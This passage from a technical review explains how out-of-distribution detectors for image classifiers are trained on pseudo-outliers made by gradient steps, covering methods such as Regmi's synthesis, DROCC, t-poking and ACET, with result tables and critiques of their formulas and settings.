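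In each batch, Stutz and colleagues leave half the images unaltered and run 40 steps of PGD on the rest to maximize confidence in any wrong class. An altered image may really belong to another class. They illustrate this with two training points that lie exactly ε apart and have different labels. Ordinary adversarial training cannot fit both labels at both points, so the classifier has to get one point wrong. With the fading target, the altered copy of the first point gets equal probabilities for all classes, while the real second point keeps its label. The best prediction at the second point is then less confident but still correct.

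The accuracy results match this. On CIFAR-10, the network trained this way had a classification error of 10.1%, compared with 8.3% after normal training and 16.6% after adversarial training on the same mix of altered and unaltered images. When it could reject inputs, it misclassified 6.7% of those it accepted, slightly fewer than the normal network's 7.4%.

### Removing the object from the image

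A more ambitious approach is to give the altered image no class at all. *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) describes one such detector, MUFAS, which trains on artificial adversarial outliers to recognise unfamiliar medical images that differ only subtly from familiar ones. A more detailed account comes from Regmi, in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. Regmi computes the gradient G of the true class's logit with respect to the image and makes the pseudo-outlier

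x′ = x + α · G

Researchers also use this gradient to draw saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a classifier's decision. Regmi often keeps only about the largest 10% of the gradient's entries by absolute value and sets the rest to zero, which protects the background when a long step destroys the object.

A short step reliably raises the true-class logit by about α times the sum of the squared entries of G, but a step long enough to destroy the object may not raise it.

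As in outlier exposure, a second loss term pushes the class probabilities of x′ towards being equal. Regmi writes this term as KL[ p(x′) ‖ uniform ] and derives a gradient of p_k(x′) − 1/K with respect to the k-th logit. That gradient belongs to KL[ uniform ‖ p(x′) ], which is the outlier-exposure loss up to a constant. When the network gives one class nearly 100%, as it does for the hardest pseudo-outliers, the gradient of the written formula is close to zero, while the outlier-exposure loss still strongly lowers that class's logit. A network trained with the written formula would therefore learn little from the pseudo-outliers that should be the most useful.

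Regmi also rescales every feature vector before the last layer to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. This fixes the vector's length and limits how large the logits can grow. The rescaling accounts for a good part of the improvement. On a dataset of car models, it lowered FPR95 from 54.9% to 40.8% with the same kind of pseudo-outliers.

Regmi tested the method on several kinds of outlier:

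- **Spurious** outliers share a misleading background or other feature with the training data. The Waterbirds dataset shows land birds and water birds, mostly on matching backgrounds, and the outliers are backgrounds without a bird. In CelebA, the task is to tell grey hair from other colours, grey hair is more common among the men, and the outliers are bald men.
- **Fine-grained** outliers are classes held out from the same dataset, such as 10 of 100 types of aircraft or 46 of 196 models of car.
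- **Conventional** outliers come from unrelated datasets.

| Training data | Outliers | Pseudo-outliers | MSP | OE | Regmi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | spurious | gradient added | 77.2 | 92.6 | 97.5 |
| CelebA | spurious | random noise added | 82.5 | 70.2 | 86.5 |
| Aircraft | fine-grained | gradient added | 80.5 | 82.9 | 89.8 |
| Cars | fine-grained | gradient added | 87.1 | 85.6 | 91.9 |
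| CIFAR-10 | conventional | random pixels shuffled | 91.1 | 92.8 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | conventional | high-gradient pixels shuffled | 78.5 | 86.8 | 91.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | conventional | gradient added | 88.8 | – | 94.0 |

*AUROC in per cent, from Regmi. The third column describes the pseudo-outliers behind the figures in the last column.*

The method had the highest AUROC on every row, and most rows included about 30 other methods. But it used gradient steps to produce the pseudo-outliers on only four of the seven datasets. For CIFAR-100 it used the gradient only to select which pixels to shuffle, and for CIFAR-10 and CelebA it didn't use the gradient at all. The results support the broader approach of damaging training images and rescaling features, but only some of them support gradient steps.

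The CIFAR tests are also fairly easy. Their outliers are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. They include none of the near-outlier sets from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, so the fine-grained tests are better evidence on near outliers.

The gains over MSP also come partly from better outlier scores. On Waterbirds, for example, a score called SCALE gives an AUROC of 91.9% on a network with ordinary training, so changing the score alone achieves most of the improvement. Regmi also chose the settings using validation outliers, so the method still uses real outliers, much as Lee and colleagues' main experiments did, even though the network never trains on them.

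Classification accuracy fell only slightly on CIFAR-10 (95.1% to 95.0%) and CIFAR-100 (77.3% to 76.6%), and it rose on cars (92.7% to 94.2%). The same comparison shows how far the field has moved since 2018. The multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis detector gets 77.9% on the CIFAR-10 row, well below MSP.

### Do altered training images resemble natural outliers?

Lee and colleagues tested the detector tuned on FGSM images on both other attacks and natural outliers. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuning on FGSM images rather than on the same kind of input as the test lowered AUROC by 0.5 to 3.3 points on three other attacks, but by 10 to 16 points on the three sets of natural outliers. For this network, FGSM images seem to have more in common with other adversarial images than with photographs of unfamiliar things.

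One possible reason is that FGSM images are too easy to recognise. The same detector separates them from ordinary images with an AUROC of 99.8%. Many different layer weights would therefore work, and tuning on these images does little to show which layers would detect a house number.

However, FGSM tuning did not worsen the CIFAR-100 DenseNet's detection of LSUN scenes, although it raised the ResNet's FPR95 by 34 points on the same outliers. Whether an altered image is a good stand-in therefore depends on the network's features as well as on the image.

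A pseudo-outlier may not need to resemble the eventual outliers if the network learns to be uncertain in a wider region around its training data. Stutz and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images changed by at most 0.03 per coordinate, then tested on random noise that PGD had adjusted to raise the network's confidence. With a threshold that accepts 99% of correctly classified images, their network accepted none of this noise, while a normally trained network accepted 83% and one with ordinary adversarial training accepted 75%. This is good evidence that low confidence can spread far beyond the altered images. However, noise is an easy test for some detectors, and the Mahalanobis detector accepted only 2.4% of it without such training. The main results also include no photographs of unfamiliar objects.

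Regmi's comparison of adding and subtracting the gradient is more informative about what makes a pseudo-outlier useful. Both operations change the same pixels by the same amount, so the images should be about equally similar to natural outliers. But adding the gradient is meant to raise the true-class logit, while subtracting is meant to lower it. Another option, shuffling the high-gradient pixels, destroys the object without following the gradient.

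| Pseudo-outliers | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| gradient added | 89.8 | 91.9 |
| gradient subtracted | 83.6 | 86.3 |
| high-gradient pixels shuffled | 83.9 | 85.4 |
| none (normal training, MSP) | 80.5 | 87.1 |

*AUROC in per cent on fine-grained outliers, from Regmi.*

Adding the gradient is clearly best for near outliers on both datasets. On cars, the alternatives do worse than MSP on a normally trained network, even though they benefit from rescaled features. This suggests that keeping the classifier confident matters more than destroying the object, at least for near outliers. The advantage largely disappears for conventional outliers. With cars as the training data, shuffling pixels gives an AUROC of 99.6% on them, and adding the gradient gives 98.8%.

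The altered image must no longer show its original class. On Waterbirds, pseudo-outliers made with a very small α overlapped heavily with the training images in the network's feature space. AUROC on spurious outliers was 90.6% with α fixed at 10 and 96.4% with α fixed at 300. The best result, 97.5%, came from starting α at 300, while the network's gradients were still unreliable, and gradually lowering it to 30 as they improved.

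## Choosing how far to step from the training data

Regmi's steps worked best when they were long enough to destroy the object, but an outward step can also be too long. A detector only has to separate the ID data from the pseudo-outliers, so if these are all far away, it can leave a wide margin around the ID data and accept any real outlier that falls inside. If the pseudo-outliers are too close, some of them are really ID data mislabeled as outliers.

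For example, suppose the ID data fill a straight line in a plane, with training points spaced 1 apart, and every pseudo-outlier must be at least r from every training point.

- With r = 0.4, a pseudo-outlier can land on the line halfway between two training points, where it is ID.
- With r = 0.6, no point on the line qualifies. The closest pseudo-outliers are between 0.33 and 0.6 from the line, so the detector learns a tight boundary.
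- With r = 3, the closest pseudo-outliers are almost 3 from the line, and the detector never learns to reject an outlier at a distance of 1.

The best r here is just over half the gap between training points. For photographs, nobody knows how large the gaps are, and they probably vary across the data.

### DROCC's shell around each training point

*DROCC* (Deep Robust One-Class Classification; Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known method that sets a minimum distance. Its training data contain a single class, such as photographs of airplanes, and everything else is OOD. The network computes one number, f(x), which should be high for ID inputs.

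DROCC assumes that the ID data lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, that is nearly flat over short distances. It also assumes that the training points cover this surface well. If both are true, most points more than a small radius r from the training data are outliers. The loss is

λ‖θ‖² + Σᵢ [ ℓ(f(xᵢ), ID) + μ · max over x̃ in Nᵢ of ℓ(f(x̃), OOD) ]

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, λ penalizes large weights, and μ sets how much the pseudo-outliers count. Nᵢ is the set of points where the search may place a pseudo-outlier for the training point xᵢ. The inner search works as in adversarial training, but the network learns to reject the point that the search finds.

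For each training image x in a batch, the search works as follows:

1. Add random Gaussian noise h with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate.
2. Compute the gradient g of ℓ(f(x + h), OOD) with respect to h, and replace h with h + η · g/‖g‖₂. This moves the point a distance η towards inputs that the network accepts as ID.
3. If h is now shorter than r, stretch it to length r. If it is longer than γr, shrink it to length γr.
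4. Repeat the second and third steps several times, then train on x + h as an outlier.

With r = 2 and γ = 2, for example, a change of (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (2.4, 3.2), while (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and stretches to (1.2, 1.6). The pseudo-outlier therefore always lands in a shell around its seed. Goyal and colleagues usually set γ to 2, but they set it to 1 for images, which reduces the shell to the surface of a sphere.

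The pseudo-outliers also solve a problem with an earlier method, DeepSVDD, which trains a network to map all ID images close to one point in feature space. A network can do this perfectly by mapping every input to that point, but then it is useless as a detector. DROCC's loss heavily penalizes such a network because it can't distinguish the training images from their pseudo-outliers.

### Why DROCC checks only one distance

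The original definition of Nᵢ requires a pseudo-outlier to be at least r from every training point. Enforcing this would mean comparing each candidate with the whole training set after every gradient step and, if the candidate is too close to any of them, finding the nearest permitted point. Goyal and colleagues therefore enforce only the distance to the pseudo-outlier's own seed, which takes a single rescaling.

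This removes the protection against mislabelled ID data. In the line example, a shell from 0.6 to 1.2 around one training point includes the neighbouring training points, which are at a distance of 1. The search also looks for points that the network most confidently accepts as ID, such as those neighbouring training points.

The risk of landing on ID data is smaller in many dimensions. If the ID images filled a 30-dimensional surface among the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image, only about 1% of a random step's squared length would run along the surface, so the step would end almost its full length away from the surface. But a gradient step is not random and could follow the surface. Goyal and colleagues report that the search did not find ID points, though they give no figures. They suggest algorithms for the stricter set as future work.

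Their other safeguard is to give the pseudo-outliers a lower weight, μ, than the training data, so that a few wrong labels do less damage. In the experiments, though, they chose μ from 0.5 and 1, and the final settings gave pseudo-outliers the full weight of 1 for four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

### DROCC's results on CIFAR-10

Goyal and colleagues trained a separate detector for each CIFAR-10 class and used the other nine classes as outliers. They compared DROCC with DeepSVDD and with a nearest-neighbour detector, whose outlier score is the distance to the closest training image. In a separate test, they compared DROCC with GEOM. GEOM applies transformations such as rotations and flips to the training images and trains a network to recognise which one it applied. If the network cannot recognise the transformation applied to a new image, GEOM treats the image as an outlier. They repeated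 this test after adding flips and rotations of up to 30 degrees to the data.

| ID class | Nearest neighbour | DeepSVDD | DROCC | GEOM | DROCC, altered data | GEOM, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 69.0 | 61.7 | 81.7 | 74.7 | 77.2 | 62.4 |
| automobile | 44.2 | 65.9 | 76.7 | 95.7 | 74.5 | 71.8 |
| bird | 68.3 | 50.8 | 66.7 | 78.1 | 67.5 | 50.6 |
| cat | 51.3 | 59.1 | 67.1 | 72.4 | 68.8 | 52.5 |
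| deer | 76.7 | 60.9 | 73.6 | 87.8 | 71.1 | 65.7 |
| dog | 50.0 | 65.7 | 74.4 | 87.8 | 71.3 | 69.6 |
| frog | 72.4 | 67.7 | 74.4 | 83.4 | 71.2 | 68.3 |
| horse | 51.1 | 67.3 | 71.4 | 95.5 | 63.5 | 84.8 |
| ship | 69.1 | 75.9 | 80.0 | 93.3 | 76.4 | 79.6 |
| truck | 43.3 | 73.1 | 76.2 | 91.3 | 74.0 | 85.7 |
| mean | 59.5 | 64.8 | 74.2 | 86.0 | 71.6 | 69.1 |

*AUROC in per cent, from Goyal and colleagues. The means are averages of the ten rows.*

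On CIFAR-10, DROCC beats DeepSVDD on every class, by over nine points on average. Nearest neighbour does better than DROCC on birds and deer, though it needs no neural network or gradient search. It compares raw pixels, which is the most direct way to apply DROCC's assumption that points far from the training data are outliers. When the ID data were points on a sine wave and the outliers were a slightly shifted copy of it, nearest neighbour got an AUROC of 100% and DROCC got 96.8%. DROCC's advantage on most CIFAR-10 classes must therefore come from what the network learns beyond distance.

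On the unaltered images, GEOM does better on nine of the ten classes, often by a wide margin. Adding flips and rotations removes most of its advantage, because a network cannot detect whether GEOM flipped an image if the original may already have been a mirror image. DROCC then does better on seven classes. Goyal and colleagues consider the altered data more realistic. That is reasonable for cameras that may point in any direction, but most photographs of cars and horses are upright, so the results on unaltered images seem more relevant to them.

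The strongest argument for DROCC is that it also works where nobody knows which transformations to use. It beat the other methods on three medical and biological tabular datasets, on recordings of brain activity and on spoken words. Its lead over the next best method was small on the last two, with an AUROC of 98.2% against 97.2% on brain activity and 70.2% against 68.4% on spoken words.

### Setting the radius

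For inputs with d coordinates, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, Goyal and colleagues recommend trying values around

r ≈ √d / 2

This rule is best understood as a rough starting value. They justify it by saying that random points are about √d apart on average, but √d is the typical distance from a point to the mean, and two independent points are about √(2d) apart.

The √d/2 rule gives a radius of about 28 for CIFAR-10 images. Goyal and colleagues' final radius was 28 for cats and ships, 8 for airplanes and automobiles, and 40 for birds. On two of the tabular datasets, they used a radius close to √d, twice the recommended value. For example, the thyroid data have six coordinates, so the rule gives about 1.2, but they used 2.5.

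They also varied the radius on several CIFAR-10 classes and found that performance fell when it was above or below the best value. A large radius left the boundary loose, while a small one led to overfitting and made the network hard to train. The best values differ by a factor of five between classes of the same dataset, so a user needs a way to choose the radius. Goyal (2020) released code with a disabled section that sets aside 9,000 training images from the other nine classes for validation. If the researchers tuned the radius this way, the published results depend on real outliers of the same kind as the test outliers, even though the network never trained on them.

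### Does DROCC need the gradient?

To test the gradient search, Goyal and colleagues trained another version of DROCC on random points from the same set Nᵢ. Its average AUROC was 69.3%, about five points below DROCC's. DROCC led by 17.5 points on deer, 9.3 on horses and 8.6 on dogs, but the random version was very slightly ahead on cats, frogs and ships. They explain that random points in so many dimensions rarely come close to the ID data.

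However, this explanation is hard to accept because the published settings make the pseudo-outliers almost entirely random. The final step size η for deer was 0.001. With 50 steps, the default in Goyal's code, the search can move a point by at most 0.05, while the point is 32 from its seed. Moving 0.05 along the gradient changes the score by about 0.05‖g‖₂. A random move of length 32 typically changes it by 32‖g‖₂/√d, or 0.58‖g‖₂, more than ten times as much.

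The main text gives larger step sizes of 0.01 and 0.1. Fifty steps of 0.1 could move a point by up to 5, which is enough for the gradient to matter a great deal. We don't know which settings the comparison used, so it is only weak evidence that the gradient improves the detector.

### Coordinates that contain only noise

A single radius can also fail because it treats all coordinates alike. Goyal and colleagues show this with points that have ten coordinates. The first two follow a sine wave, and the other eight are random noise. Two ID points typically differ by about 4 in the noisy coordinates alone, so a small radius would label ordinary variation as OOD. DROCC needed a radius of √10, or about 3.2. That is far too large for the sine wave, and the resulting boundary loosely surrounded the whole wave.

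Their extension, DROCC–LF, measures distance as

‖x̃ − x‖²_Σ = Σⱼ σⱼ (x̃ⱼ − xⱼ)², where σⱼ = |∂f(x)/∂xⱼ|

The factor σⱼ measures how strongly coordinate j affects the network's output, and DROCC–LF updates it after each pass through the data. If a useful coordinate has σ = 1 and a noisy one has σ = 0.01, a change of 1 in the useful coordinate counts as much as a change of 10 in the noisy one. When a pseudo-outlier is too close to its seed, the projection moves it away mainly along the coordinates that strongly affect the output. The projection has no simple formula, so it requires a search over one variable. On the sine-wave data, DROCC–LF recovered a nearly ideal boundary.

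DROCC–LF also trains on a limited set of real outliers to learn which coordinates matter, so it loses the main advantage of outward steps. Goyal and colleagues tested it on handwritten zeros, with handwritten ones as the training outliers. The test outliers also included zeros with half of their pixels masked. At thresholds that accepted 3% of outliers, an ordinary classifier accepted 54% of the real zeros, DROCC with the same training outliers accepted 98.2%, and DROCC–LF accepted 99.4%. Adding pseudo-outliers therefore produced most of the gain in this test, and the new distance added only 1.2 percentage points.

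The new distance had a larger effect on spoken keywords. For the keyword "Marvin", the test outliers included soundalikes such as "Marlin" and "Arvin". DROCC–LF recognised about 10% more of the real keywords than the alternatives did at the same error rate.

### Adjusting the step during training

Krumbiegel and colleagues adjust the step length automatically with a procedure called t-poking. It checks the detector after every batch, pass through the data or full training run, and a typical test is whether the mean confidence on ID inputs is still at least 0.95. The result determines the next step length t:

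- If the detector fails, the pseudo-outliers are probably too close to the ID data, so t must grow. The procedure multiplies it by a back-off factor, which has to be greater than 1.
- If the detector passes, there is room for a tighter boundary, so t must shrink. The procedure multiplies it by a poking factor, which has to be less than 1.

The June 2026 version of the paper prints both factors as greater than 1, but this must be an error because t would grow forever. Tyree, Rupp and colleagues gave the poking factor as less than 1 in the first version, from March 2025. With a poking factor of 0.8, for example, t would fall from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.64 as long as the detector passed. If it failed at 0.64, a back-off factor of 1.25 would return t to 0.8. The procedure gradually adjusts the poking factor so that t stabilizes.

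This test needs only ID data, not a validation set of real outliers. It should use ID inputs that the detector has not trained on, since a flexible network could memorise its training points and stay confident about them while rejecting everything in between. Because t-poking finds one step length, or one distribution of lengths, for all seeds, it cannot take shorter steps where the training data are dense and longer ones where they are sparse.

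Tyree and colleagues compared several kinds of pseudo-outliers on three toy problems. In the first two, the ID data lie on a line and on a wavy circle in a plane. In the third, the "haystack", the ID data have ten coordinates, one of which is constant, and any point with a different value in that coordinate is OOD. Precision here means the share of the detector's total confidence that goes to points that are really ID.

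| Pseudo-outliers | Precision: line | Precision: circle | Precision: haystack | AUROC: line | AUROC: circle | AUROC: haystack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform random points | 70.2 | 31.6 | 1.0 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 54.7 |
| FGSM, ε = 1 | 26.0 | 24.2 | 1.1 | 99.7 | 96.3 | 98.2 |
| FGSM, random ε from 0 to 1 | 81.0 | 38.3 | 17.4 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 99.3 |
| FGSM, random ε, overlap weights | 81.9 | 35.2 | 12.3 | 99.9 | 97.6 | 99.4 |
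| FGSM, t-poking | 91.4 | 39.3 | 28.9 | 100.0 | 97.4 | 99.9 |
| none (autoencoder) | 93.7 | 49.0 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

*In per cent, from Tyree and colleagues. The autoencoder's outlier score is the Mahalanobis distance of its reconstruction errors.*

A step of ε = 1 is too long. On the line, the AUROC is 99.7%, so the detector almost always ranks ID points above outliers. But only 26% of its confidence goes to ID points, because the boundary is so loose that many outliers also get high confidence. AUROC can be high despite this problem because it measures only the ranking.

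T-poking has the highest precision of the FGSM variants on all three problems. Drawing ε at random is almost as precise on the circle, and on the line it took 57 seconds, compared with about 3,000 for t-poking. Tyree and colleagues attribute much of the FGSM methods' running time to slow gradient code. Random step lengths are a sensible default because they put some pseudo-outliers close to the ID data and others further away, although the closest ones are the most likely to have the wrong label.

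These tests give FGSM a large advantage because the gradients come from an ideal detector based on the true shape of each toy dataset. With real data, the gradients would come from an imperfect network and would sometimes point along the ID data instead of away from them. Despite their advantage in these tests, all the FGSM variants have lower precision than an autoencoder trained without pseudo-outliers, which reaches 89% on the haystack against 29% for t-poking. FGSM training is clearly better only in AUROC on the line.

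### Discounting pseudo-outliers that overlap the ID data

Krumbiegel and colleagues weight each pseudo-outlier x by w(x) = 1 − p_ID(x) / max(p_ID(x), p_OOD(x)), so pseudo-outliers can land among the ID data but have less influence there. If the ID density at a point is 0.2 and the pseudo-outlier density is 0.5, the weight is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

The effect on the detector is easy to work out if training uses equal numbers of ID points and pseudo-outliers. Without weights, the best possible classifier gives x a confidence of

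p_ID(x) / (p_ID(x) + p_OOD(x))

for being ID, which in the example is 0.2/0.7, or 29%. With weights, the pseudo-outlier density counts as only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the confidence rises to 0.2/0.5, or 40%. Where the two densities are equal, it rises from 50% to 100%. The weights therefore prevent pseudo-outliers from lowering the detector's confidence in regions where ID data are at least as common.

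They can also loosen the boundary if the density estimate is poor. An estimate that is too smooth assigns some ID density to points outside the ID data, so correctly labeled pseudo-outliers there lose influence. This happened on the haystack, where the ID data have an exact value in one coordinate but the estimate spread them over a range. Precision fell from 17.4% to 12.3%. It also fell slightly on the circle and rose by less than one point on the line.

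The weights seem more useful for making confidence values accurate. In the 2026 version, Krumbiegel and colleagues test them on airborne particle paths. Their autoencoder already separated ID data from outliers perfectly, but its confidence on ID data was too low. After training with weighted pseudo-outliers, its confidence matched the actual share of ID inputs almost exactly, though its AUROC fell slightly. The outliers in this test were independent random numbers, which are much easier to recognise than a realistic but unfamiliar particle path.

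### Training a generator to keep a set distance

Amigo Galán, Bui and Marks (2021), in *Cascade Watchdog*, train a second network to make an outlier at a set distance from each training image. The gradients change this generator's weights instead of the image itself. They first train an autoencoder on handwritten digits. The generator's loss then uses two measurements, the distance u between the seed and the generated image, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error v for the generated image:

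( |t − u| + max(0, u − t) + |t − v| + max(0, v − t) ) / 4

The image's distance from its seed and the autoencoder's reconstruction error v should both equal the target distance t, and overshooting is penalized twice as much as falling short. DROCC has no equivalent of v. An image can be far from its seed and still be a good digit, but the autoencoder would then reproduce it well and v would be too low. Measuring the reconstruction error takes less computation than checking the distance to every training image, and it can substitute for that check as long as the autoencoder reconstructs outliers badly.

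The detector has two stages. The autoencoder first rejects images with a reconstruction error above 5, and a classifier trained on the generated outliers checks the rest. Of 10,000 pictures of clothing, the autoencoder rejected 9,347. The classifier caught 40% of the remaining 653 on average without rejecting any digits, or 77% if it was allowed to reject 3% of the digits. The 77% figure had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across the ten training runs.

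Amigo Galán and colleagues got the best results when the generated images had an average reconstruction error of 4.14, slightly below the autoencoder's rejection threshold. This makes sense because the classifier only receives images that the autoencoder has accepted. *Generatively Augmented Neural Network Watchdog for Image Classification Networks* (Bui, Amigo and Marks, 2021) describes a similar detector for unfamiliar traffic signs. Its autoencoder accepted images with a similarity of at least 0.85 to their reconstructions, and the generator's target was also in the accepted range, at 0.90.

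## Moving noise and generated images towards the training data

Inward steps largely avoid the mislabelling that makes outward steps risky, as long as the seeds are clearly not ID. Hein and colleagues' ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training) starts from noise, and Botschen and colleagues' Adversarial Outlier Exposure (AOE) starts from distorted pictures made by an image generator. Both groups also trained networks on the same seeds without gradient steps, so their experiments show how much the steps contribute.

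### Why training cannot remove overconfidence far from the data

ACET grew out of Hein and colleagues' theorem that ReLU networks become overconfident far from the data. In each of the network's finitely many regions r, the logits are f(x) = V_r x + a_r, where the matrix V_r has one row for each class. If no V_r has two identical rows, then for almost every input x there is a class k with

p_k(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

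The proof relies on the regions being convex, which means that a region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The points αx form a ray, and a ray cannot leave a convex region and come back to it later. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. In that last region, the logit of class i is α(vᵢ · x) + aᵢ, where vᵢ is the i-th row of the matrix. If class k has the largest slope vᵢ · x, its probability is

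p_k(αx) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(α(vᵢ − v_k) · x + aᵢ − a_k))

where the sum runs over the other classes. Every exponential in it shrinks to zero as α grows.

For example, suppose two classes have slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and offsets of −2 and 1. At α = 1 the logits are −1.7 and 1.1, so the second class has probability 94%. The logits are equal at α = 15, and at α = 50 they are 13 and 6, which gives the first class probability 99.9%. The only exceptions are rays on which two classes tie for the largest slope.

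Training can change the slopes and offsets, but any remaining difference between the two largest slopes eventually outweighs the offsets. Hein and colleagues know of no way to force the slopes to be equal. Dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't help either, because it only makes the slopes smaller, so the network reaches the same confidence further out.

Training can still increase how much noise must be scaled up before the network becomes overconfident. To measure this, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by larger and larger factors until the network reached 99.9% confidence. They also clipped the scaled images to the valid pixel range and counted how many got a confidence above 95%.

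| Training data | Median factor, normal training | Median factor, ACET | Overconfident after clipping, normal training | Overconfident after clipping, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| house numbers | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

*From Hein and colleagues.*

Every network eventually became overconfident, as the theorem predicts. On CIFAR-100, ACET did not move the point where this happens. But only the valid pixel range matters for images, and within that range ACET helped on all four datasets, though only by half on house numbers.

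A real cure requires a different architecture. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, add a second network that estimates the probability q(x) that an input is ID, and combine it with the classifier:

p(y | x) = q(x) · p_classifier(y | x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

The second network computes q(x) from a single number g(x), and q(x) approaches zero as g(x) becomes very negative. All the weights in its last layer are negative, and the inputs to that layer come from ReLU units, so they are never negative. Far along a ray, each of these inputs changes linearly, so it must stay constant or grow to avoid becoming negative. If at least one grows, g(x) falls without limit and every class ends up with probability 1/K. Meinke and colleagues found that this condition held wherever they checked it. The change barely reduces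 accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is 94.99% compared with 95.01% for a normal network.

Another proposed remedy is to average the predictions over many plausible sets of weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the overconfidence mainly to using a single set and ignoring how uncertain the weights are. Despite the title, the fix is only partial. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out that with two classes and a simple Gaussian approximation, the confidence far from the data settles at a constant below 100% that need not be close to 50%, because the logit grows with distance as fast as the uncertainty does.

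The theorem is also narrower than people often assume. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) stresses that it is about ReLU networks. It doesn't cover, for example, a network that first rescales every input to a fixed length and so gives x and αx the same output for any positive α.

### Training on noise, with and without a search

Since real images cannot be infinitely far from the data, Hein and colleagues looked for a training method that lowers confidence within the pixel range. The simpler of their two methods, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), fills half of every batch with noise images and adds this term to the classification loss:

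λ · average over noise images z of [ maxₖ log p_k(z) ]

The term is lowest when all classes have the same probability. ACET replaces each noise image with the most confident point near it:

λ · average over noise images z of [ max over u with ‖u − z‖∞ ≤ ε of maxₖ log p_k(u) ]

Hein and colleagues make half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images, which keeps the colours but destroys the objects. For the other half, they draw pixel values uniformly at random. They then blur all the images so that neighbouring pixels have similar values, as in a photograph, and stretch the contrast back to the full range.

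For ACET, PGD takes 40 steps of 0.0075 on pixels between 0 and 1. The steps add up to the limit, ε = 0.3, so a pixel reaches it only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. A change of 0.3 is about 77 of the 255 brightness levels, much larger than is usual for adversarial examples. It is fairly safe here because the altered images that Hein and colleagues show still look like noise.

ACET's loss has much the same weakness as the formula Regmi writes down. Its derivative with respect to the largest logit is 1 − p_k, which is only 0.001 when the confidence is 99.9%, so ACET gets the weakest correction from the points where the network is most overconfident. This may matter little in practice, because the networks train on noise from the start and have less chance to become that confident on it. The small gradient doesn't affect PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign.

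The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. "Adversarial noise" is noise that PGD has altered to raise the confidence of the network under test.

| Test outliers | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| noise | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| adversarial noise | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| house numbers | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| LSUN classrooms | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
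| ImageNet photographs | 85.8 | 85.3 | 85.9 |

*AUROC in per cent, from Hein and colleagues.*

An AUROC of 3.5% means that the normal network is almost always more confident about adversarial noise than about real CIFAR-10 photographs. CEDA detects ordinary noise perfectly but does no better than the normal network once PGD has altered the noise. This is the clearest evidence for using adversarial search in training, because random samples cannot cover the space around noise images, and confident points remain close to the ones the network trained on. The test suits ACET because it uses the same noise and the same ε as training, although the attack takes 200 steps instead of 40.

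On natural images the search adds very little. ACET raises AUROC on house numbers by 13.1 points, but CEDA gets 12.8 of those points without any gradient steps. On the three sets of photographs, neither method makes much difference, and on classrooms ACET is slightly worse than normal training. Hein and colleagues note that confidence is harder to reduce when the outliers have a similar image structure to the training data. House numbers are probably easier because, like the smoothed noise, they are blurry and have little detail.

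The search helps more with other training data. With house numbers as the training data, AUROC on ImageNet photographs rises from 93.9% with normal training to 95.5% with CEDA and 97.7% with ACET. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, AUROC on house numbers rises from 71.0% to 87.4% and then 91.2%. Across the 15 combinations of training data and natural outliers that Hein and colleagues tested, noise raises AUROC by an average of 2.7 points and the search adds another 1.0. The search helps in 13 of the 15, so the benefit looks real, but it is small for 40 extra passes through the network per batch.

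ACET costs no accuracy. On CIFAR-10 its classification error was 8.4%, against 8.9% for both normal training and CEDA.

### Using photographs as seeds instead of noise

Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET with varied photographs from OpenImages as seeds and a much smaller ε of 0.01. Their comparison with ordinary outlier exposure on the same photographs shows the effect of using seeds closer to the training data.

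| Training data | Method | Accuracy | House numbers | LSUN classrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | normal training | 95.0 | 93.8 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | OE | 94.9 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 93.4 | 99.3 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | normal training | 77.4 | 81.9 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | OE | 77.3 | 92.3 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 73.0 | 97.8 | 75.8 |

*Accuracy and AUROC in per cent, from Meinke and colleagues.*

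The search improves detection of house numbers but worsens detection of classrooms so much that ACET does worse there than a normally trained network. It also lowers accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than four on CIFAR-100. This is probably because low confidence around every photograph of a street or a kitchen conflicts with the classification task, while low confidence around a noise image doesn't. Meinke and colleagues also found ACET's training unreliable, with some runs producing networks with almost no resistance to attack, so a different run might have given somewhat different figures.

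### Adversarial Outlier Exposure

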